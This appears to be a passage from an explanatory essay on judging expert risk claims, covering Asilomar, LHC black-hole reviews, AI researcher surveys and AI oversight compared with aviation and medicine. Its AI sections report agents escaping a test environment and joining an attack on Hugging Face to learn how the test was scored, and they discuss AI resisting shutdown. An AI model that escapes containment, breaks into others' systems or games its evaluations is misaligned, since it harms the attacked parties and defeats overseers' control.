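Experts can also be too worried. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes might escape from the laboratory (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, 2025).

In April 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg led a committee of leading recombinant DNA researchers. They recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, a government committee to draft safety guidelines, and an international meeting, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Their letter appeared in *Science* that July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In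 February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists had little data on the risks, and they concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

The US National Institutes of Health issued its rules in 1976, matching precautions to the presumed danger of each experiment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into laboratory bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The agency relaxed its rules substantially in 1979 and again in the early 1980s. No known epidemic has come from the technique, which is now used to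 make insulin for people with diabetes.

Whether the caution was a mistake depends on what the biologists could have known in 1974. Suppose a pause does one unit of harm, through delayed medicines and lost work, and an escape would do 10,000. If pausing would prevent an escape, it is justified as long as the chance of an escape is above 1 in 10,000. Nobody in 1974 could show that the chance was lower than that, so a pause was reasonable even though the danger turned out to be small.

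This argument is too broad, because anyone who imagines a bad enough disaster can use it to justify never resuming the experiments. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later came to see the alarm as a mistake. The moratorium's limits reduced the harm it did: it covered only some experiments, lasted about seven months, and led to a meeting where participants could end it. The strict rules that followed are harder to defend because they lasted for years and slowed a great deal of harmless work, although they also gave researchers time to collect the evidence for relaxing them.

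The biologists said that they couldn't rule out a disaster, not that one was likely, so their warning was not a failed forecast like NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000. They also delayed their own experiments, which is good evidence that they were sincere, though not that the bacteria were dangerous.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Some outsiders feared that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, would produce a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, but specialists were calm. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, asked a group of physicists to review the danger before the machine started. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued mainly from cosmic rays, the fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth.

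In the collider, two beams of protons meet head-on with a combined energy of about 1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts. A cosmic ray hits a proton that is almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. If the cosmic ray has energy *E*, and *m* is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 10⁹ electronvolts, the energy available for making new particles is roughly

√(2*Em*)

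To match the collider's collisions, a cosmic ray must have an energy *E* of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Measured rates imply that about 250,000 such rays hit the Earth each second, which makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions in 4.5 billion years. Physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the collider's two largest detectors over their planned lifetime, so cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 100,000 such programmes on the Earth. On the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, they have produced the equivalent of about a billion.

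By the rule of three, 100,000 runs without a disaster would limit the risk per programme to about 3 in 100,000. But the survival of the Earth or the Sun is hard to use as evidence, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. The earlier analysis of the American collider ran into the same problem. Other stars avoid it, because we would still be here to see them destroyed. Ellis and colleagues estimate that the equivalent of about 10³¹ collider programmes has already taken place in the visible universe, with no sign of large-scale consequences.

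The rule also assumes that the past runs resemble the new one, which was not entirely true here. Anything a cosmic ray creates on hitting the Earth is moving very fast and might fly straight through, while something made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that electrically charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun anyway. Neutral ones might not have, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them too, and those stars have survived. In versions of the theory where the black holes would grow too slowly to destroy such a star, the Earth would also last for billions of years.

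The cosmic-ray argument requires much less trust in physicists' theories than a simple assurance that they had considered the matter and saw no danger. It covers particles that nobody has thought of, as long as cosmic rays would make them too, and much of it is arithmetic that a patient outsider can repeat. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) reached similar totals in a separate calculation, with 6 × 10²² collisions on the Earth in 4 billion years. An outsider can't check the part about how a black hole would slow down and grow inside a star.

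The law article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives reasons for suspicion about CERN's 2008 review. CERN's previous report, in 2003, had relied on the theory that small black holes evaporate, which no experiment had confirmed. The 2008 review relied on cosmic rays instead, but was presented as a continuation of the earlier work. It also made stronger claims than the detailed study behind it, whose argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs. A CERN committee then called the result "proof". Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and one of them had co-written the detailed study.

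When experts change their reasons but keep their conclusion, a non-specialist may reasonably wonder whether they started from the conclusion. She should have given the word "proof" less weight. But the new argument was better, and it didn't depend on the old one being true. It also relied on observations of white dwarfs by astronomers, who would have had no reason to make them up to help CERN.

In their review, Ellis and colleagues even proposed a test for the older fear that the American collider might make matter which converts the Earth into more of itself. If a particular model of the heat was right, such matter should be about as likely to form in collisions of heavy nuclei as an ice cube in a furnace. They wrote that the first thousand of these collisions would be enough for an initial check of the model.

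### Why some reassurances held

CERN wanted to run its collider, just as NASA wanted to launch and Boeing wanted to sell aircraft, and CERN's physicists sounded at least as confident. An outsider could not have used confidence or self-interest to tell CERN's correct reassurance from the false ones NASA and Boeing gave.

A non-specialist could have asked whether the experts had seen conditions at least as severe as those they were vouching for. Physicists had, since the strongest cosmic rays carry about a thousand times the energy needed to match the Large Hadron Collider's collisions. But NASA had never launched a Shuttle with its seals as cold as *Challenger*'s, and Moody's had estimated its correlations from years in which house prices mostly rose.

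It would also have helped her to ask whether the experts had counted the harm itself, which the cardiologists had not done. The physicists looked for destroyed stars, and the doctors who tested zidovudine in pregnancy counted infected babies. She could also have looked for the strongest objection and checked how the experts had dealt with it. CERN's reviewers published the problem of slow black holes along with their answer, whereas Boeing did not tell its regulator that its test pilot had responded slowly.

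These questions are easier to answer in hindsight, and a reassurance does better on them when nature or earlier practice has already tested the danger. Biologists in 1975 had no evidence comparable to cosmic rays, so they began with weakened bacteria and strict rules, and gave their reassurance only after they had experimental results.

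## Weighing what AI researchers say about the danger of AI

Biologists could check their fears about recombinant DNA by giving altered bacteria to mice. Nobody can run a similar test on AI systems that don't exist yet, so the public has to rely largely on what researchers expect. A warning from one researcher, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, doesn't show how many others agree with him. Surveys can help measure that agreement, although they have problems too.

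### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies, or about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

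The most quoted question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Some researchers got a version limited to disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, or to the next 100 years. Across all three versions, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

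These estimates cover both human extinction and a world in which people survive with no say over their future. But headlines about the 2023 round all said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists combining the two outcomes among the survey's real weaknesses, and thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of what researchers have in mind.

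The median for the general question doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent, but this may reflect only a small change of opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump when only a few of them change their answers. Suppose 49 percent of researchers answer 10 percent or more one year and 51 percent do so the next, while the rest answer 5 percent or less. The median doubles, although only one researcher in 50 has changed their answer. The actual mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

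The people who know most about the newest systems are probably under-represented. Portfolio reports that frontier developers now publish less at the six venues, so fewer of their staff received invitations. Including more insiders might not have produced one clear answer, since the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, some of them at frontier developers, were also divided on the risks. The survey results were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the events of 2025 and 2026.

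### Who chose to answer

Nine in ten of the people invited to take Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not reply. The previous round had a response rate of 15 percent, and a reader had already objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened that survey, and would have given lower estimates of the danger if they had.

The replies alone are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. About 760 people put the risk at 10 percent or more, which is only 4 percent of those invited. It is hard to believe that everyone who didn't reply thought the risk was lower, but a milder bias is possible. If about 22 percent of them put the risk that high, the share among everyone invited would be 25 percent, instead of the 51 percent among those who replied. Self-selection can have large effects, as it probably did among the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential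 Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Grace gives several reasons to think the bias in the 2023 survey was small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Women were less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher risk figures, so their lower response rate would have reduced the survey's overall estimate of risk.

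AI Impacts also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3 percent called it a particular interest. If all of them were activists who gave the highest figures in the survey, and AI Impacts had thrown out their answers, the new median would have been roughly the old 45th percentile, which Grace says was still 5 percent.

The 2024 median is less robust. If the same share of respondents were activists and all of them answered 10 percent or more, then without them only about 45 percent of respondents would have answered 10 percent or more, and the median would fall below 10 percent. A careful reader could say that the typical respondent in 2024 put the risk between 5 and 10 percent.

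In 2023, respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already very worried about AI. But many respondents, by their own account, had hardly considered the question. Their training in machine learning gives them a better starting point than the public, but an estimate from someone who has discussed a danger only a few times is a first impression. A non-specialist should give that estimate less weight than the same person's view of how to train a model.

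### How much the wording matters

The survey has two questions about the pace of progress: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when it will be possible to automate every occupation. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave the first a 50 percent chance of happening by 2042 and the second the same chance by 2098.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is unclear why any occupation would remain beyond them for another 56 years. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. It was even larger in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). One guess is that people think of computer tests when they read "task" and of nurses and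 plumbers when they read "occupation".

The extinction answers have a smaller flaw of the same kind. In 2023, AI Impacts asked one randomly chosen group how likely a disaster from any advance in AI was, and their median estimate was 5 percent. It asked another group only about disasters due to people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps the mention of losing control brought a particular danger to mind.

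*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a much larger effect in a 2023 study by the institute, which studies how well people predict and runs regular surveys on AI. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent, or 1 in 20. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

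If AI researchers do the same, their 5 and 10 percent figures might mean little more than "unlikely". Grace doubts this, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave figures well above 5 percent, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance. She adds that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, though one would expect lower ones if careful thought led to tiny numbers.

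These are reasonable replies, but the examples may have pushed people towards low answers, so it isn't clear which format gets closer to what they believe. The size of the effect among AI researchers is unknown, but AI Impacts could measure it in its own survey by asking a random half of respondents for odds.

Survey organisers can also misreport what they asked. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters, three scenarios for AI in 2030. It asked what share of the panel would later say that each scenario matched reality best, but reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who felt certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute reworded *Introducing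 LEAP* to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

### Comparing dangers and dates

Experts who seem to disagree about the danger of AI are sometimes answering different questions. But in an earlier tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, how likely extinction from AI was by 2100. The specialists' estimate was about 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was roughly ten times lower.

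In late spring 2026, the institute asked its panel about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, called these surveys the best attempt at an answer it knew of and concluded that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are still worrying. The panel also considers political harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives about a 25 percent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

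Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts in a Delphi panel, whose members revise their answers over anonymous rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe could involve deaths, financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

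| Who answered | Event | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
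| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Some of these answers are compatible. Someone could accept both the tournament's 3 percent and the survey's 10 percent, because an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The Delphi figures don't conflict with either, since Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. But Hubinger and the tournament's specialists disagree. Extinction within a decade would also be extinction by 2100, so anyone who gives extinction within a decade more than a 10 percent chance must give extinction by 2100 at least the same chance.

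A reader can test the Delphi figures for consistency too. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The panel's answers imply a lower figure than this because the risks overlap. One cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. The answers still imply at least a 21.5 percent chance of some AI catastrophe within five years, because that was the average answer for dangerous capabilities alone. The panellists may believe this, but they rated the risks one at a time and may never have considered the combined probability.

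The researchers also disagreed about which risks mattered most. Each named three main concerns, and the most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of the lists.

### How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Forecasts about AI whose dates have passed show how well people in and around the field predict its progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how fast scores would rise on three standard tests of language models. The institute said in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

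The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who use evidence well should move a date later about as often as they move it earlier, because their forecasts should already include any trend they could foresee. All three revisions moved the date earlier, which suggests that researchers were repeatedly surprised. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only three revisions and AI Impacts invited people from more venues after 2022.

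Other predictions about AI have come true late or not at all. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests. But some of the field's leaders have overestimated what it could do at work, where a system also has to handle unusual cases and someone has to take responsibility for mistakes.

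More forecasts will soon be testable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance each that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Non-specialists will be able to check at least the first two. Experts sometimes disagree so widely that many of their forecasts will look badly wrong. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent.

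Even a perfect record on such questions would say little about extinction. Let C stand for the arrival, by some date, of AI far more capable than people, and let X stand for extinction from such AI by the same date. Then

P(X) = P(C) × P(X|C)

Suppose a forecaster gives C a 40 percent chance and thinks extinction would follow in 5 percent of cases. Her estimate of the chance of extinction is then 2 percent. If she learns that she has been underestimating progress and doubles the chance of C to 80 percent, her estimate rises to 4 percent. But if the chance of extinction given C is actually 50 percent, her original estimate should have been 20 percent. The record of AI forecasts can be used to check only judgements about C. Because C has never happened, nobody has a record of predicting whether extinction would follow it, which is where most of the disagreement about extinction lies.

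### The dispute over using the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, given this lack of evidence, policymakers shouldn't rely on such estimates. They consider three ways to estimate a risk. An insurer can count past accidents, but no set of past cases resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a tested theory, but no such theory predicts what advanced AI would do. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that expressing a feeling as a number doesn't make it evidence.

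They also doubt that skilled forecasters can help, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize mistakes about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to events that happen one time in 1,000. A common rule scores each forecast by the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, her exaggeration adds 0.009², or about 0.00008, to her average error. Giving a 60 percent chance to a fair coin landing heads would add 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. She could therefore exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still rank among the best forecasters.

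Narayanan and Kapoor think a government must be able to justify restrictions to citizens who reasonably reject its beliefs, and that it can't do so by citing researchers' estimates of the risk. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low.

Grace concedes that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and that there is little reason to think them highly reliable, but she gives two reasons to listen anyway. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People often used to assume that none were, which would have been a good reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true. Second, she argues that governments have to guess about AI's dangers whether they restrict it or leave it alone, and that many informed people's open guesses are often better than the hidden guess of whoever makes the decision.

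Grace's first argument holds up well against the low response rate. Even if everyone who ignored the 2024 survey was unworried, hundreds of published AI researchers still put the danger at 10 percent or more. That disproves the claim that insiders are confident of safety, though it doesn't show that most of them are worried. The wording problem is a more serious threat to her argument. If those researchers would have answered "1 in 15 million" to a differently worded question, the old assumption that insiders are confident might have been right. Grace has good but indirect reasons to doubt this.

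Her second argument answers only part of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that every policy rests on guesses and still ask officials to prefer policies that depend least on any one guess. Grace herself says the survey results should usually prompt urgent research rather than action on the exact figures. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, since neither thinks a median of 10 percent should go into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured accident rate.

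### Why some researchers are not worried

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton in 2019 for work on neural networks, gives two main reasons not to be alarmed about AI. He believes language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a working model of the physical world. He also argues that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate. In his view, humans want power because they evolved as social animals, whereas engineers will choose an AI system's goals and can build limits into it.

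His first reason has respectable support. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough. But this reason concerns when and how dangerous AI might arrive, so it offers no reassurance about systems built by the method LeCun prefers. He also has a financial interest, since he left Meta to found a company that works on such a method and will gain if investors give up on language models.

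The other reason, if it is right, applies to AI of any kind. Safety researchers reply that a system could resist its operators without wanting power, because it can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. They call this instrumental convergence, and about half the AI experts in Field's survey expected something like it. In 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times. Nobody had given them the goal of hacking that company. The incident gives some reason to doubt LeCun's confidence in engineers' control, since it shows that AI systems can choose harmful means their makers did not intend, but it doesn't show that they would try to take power from people.

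Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, relied partly on other experts' opinions in judging the danger of AI. In 2016 he asked fellows of the main American association for AI when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years and none expected it sooner. Another 67.5 percent thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25 percent said it would never happen. He concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

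The dates in Etzioni's 2016 poll and the AI Impacts survey of the same year agree quite well, although the two can seem to contradict each other. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better than people within 45 years, which is also beyond Etzioni's 25-year limit. By December 2024, the 50 percent date was only 18 years away. The two groups answered different questions, since Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a higher standard than doing every task better than people. Even so, anyone who felt reassured in 2016 because experts thought the danger was more than a generation away has less reason to feel that way now.

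Etzioni also distinguishes intelligence from autonomy. A program can play chess better than any human without deciding to play. This is a good reply to the idea that a clever enough machine must develop its own ambitions, but companies are now choosing to sell autonomy as well. The Los Angeles Times describes AI agents that contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. If systems become dangerous only when people let them act alone, the risk depends heavily on how much people delegate, and computing experts have no special ability to predict that.

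### What researchers agree on

In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of researchers wanted more or much more research on AI safety. Many of them might expect extra research money to benefit their field, but most don't work on safety, so the money could just as easily go to others. Researchers also broadly agreed about some familiar harms. Portfolio reports that 83 percent thought AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77 percent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. None of these shares is close to Vickers's 95 percent, but they are large majorities of a sample that disagrees about much else.

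Forty-six percent were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can give a disaster a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. They are a reason not to describe AI researchers as preoccupied with extinction.

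Researchers split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 survey, 34 percent said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose slower progress, and 29 percent chose the current pace. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. About 30 percent of respondents to that poll thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent thought it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent thought it not plausible at all.

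Researchers also disagree about whether current methods will lead to AGI and whether such systems would resist control. Building and testing more capable systems could settle those disputes, at least in part. The probability of extinction is harder to settle this way because it also depends on what governments, companies and criminals will do with machines that nobody has yet built. Two competent, honest researchers may put it at 1 percent and 30 percent, and neither can currently show that the other is wrong.

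## Comparing AI with aircraft and medical treatment

When some competent researchers put a risk from AI at 1 percent and others put it at 30 percent, a non-specialist may compare AI with something she already trusts, usually aircraft or medicine. People use these comparisons to argue for opposite conclusions. Some say she should accept AI researchers' reassurances as she accepts her doctor's. Others say she should refuse AI as she would refuse to board a plane whose engineers expected it to crash. To judge either argument, she first needs to know why planes and medicines deserve trust.

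### What an airline passenger relies on

Aircraft designers list the ways each system could fail and classify each failure by how bad it would be. Under American and European guidance, a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work much harder, may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill or badly injure a few people, must be rarer than once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the plane, must be rarer than once in a billion hours. Designers must also show that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

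Regulators derived the last figure from old accident records. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident in every million hours, and failures of the plane's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. The limit for each one is therefore

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

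The 100 was a round guess. Nobody can confirm the result with test flights, because by the rule of three that would take three billion hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead test the parts and analyse how they could fail together, and a regulator checks this work before certifying the design. That check can fail when the regulator leaves too much of it to the manufacturer's own staff, as happened with the 737 MAX.

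After a crash, investigators try to find the cause. In the United States they work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the aviation regulator and can therefore criticise it. Under international rules, investigations are meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The process can be slow. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions widespread delays in completing investigations.

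Pilots also report mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic control instruction, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

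Passengers can see how well all this works without understanding it, because people count accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. The rate was 1.42 in 2024 and averaged 1.27 over the five years to 2025. Eight of the 51 accidents killed people, but IATA counted only one fatal accident in 2023, so a single year is a poor guide. According to Connecting Travel, IATA's director general said there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. At that rate, someone who took one flight a day would go more than 15,000 years, on average, before being on a flight with a fatal accident.

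IATA would struggle to hide an airliner crash, even though it has an interest in making flying look safe. A more serious limitation is that an average doesn't describe every flight. Africa's accident rate in 2025 was 7.86 per million flights, about six times the world average. A new aircraft design also has no safety record of its own, so its first passengers depend more on certification than later ones do.

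### What a patient relies on

Researchers test a new drug on people in stages. They first give it to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then to as many as a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. If it does, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in randomised trials, usually on several hundred or several thousand patients. They expose more people to the drug only if the earlier results justify the risk, and most drugs fail at some stage.

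The company then has to convince a regulator that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the company's safety data were inadequate. She did not know that the drug harmed unborn children. Doctors in other countries were already prescribing it, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects.

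Even good trials miss rare side effects. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a heart attack, the drug could still cause a heart attack in one of every 1,000 people who take it. Doctors and companies therefore keep reporting suspected harms after approval, and some trials continue. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The company later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, and the risk of such payouts gives other companies a financial reason to look for harms early.

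A patient can also ask for a second opinion or refuse treatment, while a passenger who notices something odd during a flight can do neither. But patients are not fully protected. Surgeons can adopt a new operation without the trials that a new drug needs, and regulators had licensed the heart-rhythm drugs that CAST found to increase deaths.

In both aviation and medicine, trust in an expert depends mostly on the system around them. A mediocre doctor who prescribes a licensed drug at the standard dose gives her patient the benefit of trials she took no part in, which even a brilliant, sincere doctor can't do with an untested remedy. Airline passengers similarly rely mostly on the system, and rarely know their pilot's name.

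### Which of these safeguards AI has

Frontier developers run most of the tests on their own models and decide which results should delay a release. Outside evaluators test some models, usually with the developer's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model.

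AI's closest equivalent to an aircraft crash investigation followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could beat it.

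This investigation compares well with air crash investigations in some ways. Its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and the investigators published them within about two months, while a crash report often takes more than a year. But they had no legal power to demand evidence, and another company could choose not to invite investigators, whereas an airline cannot refuse a crash investigation.

Governments have begun to acquire some powers over AI developers. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, including those of frontier developers, from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that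 the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

California already requires frontier AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). At the end of September 2026, the heads of six technology companies voluntarily signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as companies policing themselves.

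The table compares the safeguards as they stood in early October 2026.

| Safeguard | Aircraft | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Each catastrophic failure rarer than once in a billion flight hours | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Developers mostly set their own; no agreed limit for the risk of extinction |
| Tests before release | Manufacturer tests to the regulator's rules | Staged trials on people | Developers run most tests; outsiders join by agreement |
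| Permission to release | Regulator certifies the design | Regulator licenses the drug | None needed in the US or EU |
| Investigation of accidents | Official investigators with legal powers | Regulators, hospitals and courts | METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack by invitation |
| Reports of lesser incidents | Confidential reports, including near misses | Reports of suspected side effects | Some legal duties to report serious incidents; a volunteer-run public database |
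| Power to stop use | Regulator can ground a fleet | Regulator can withdraw a drug | European Commission can order a model's withdrawal; New York's law not yet in force |
| Outside audits | Regulators inspect airlines and factories | Regulators inspect trials and factories | Promised in a voluntary accord |
| Measured record | One fatal accident per 5.6 million flights | Trial results and later monitoring | None for extinction |

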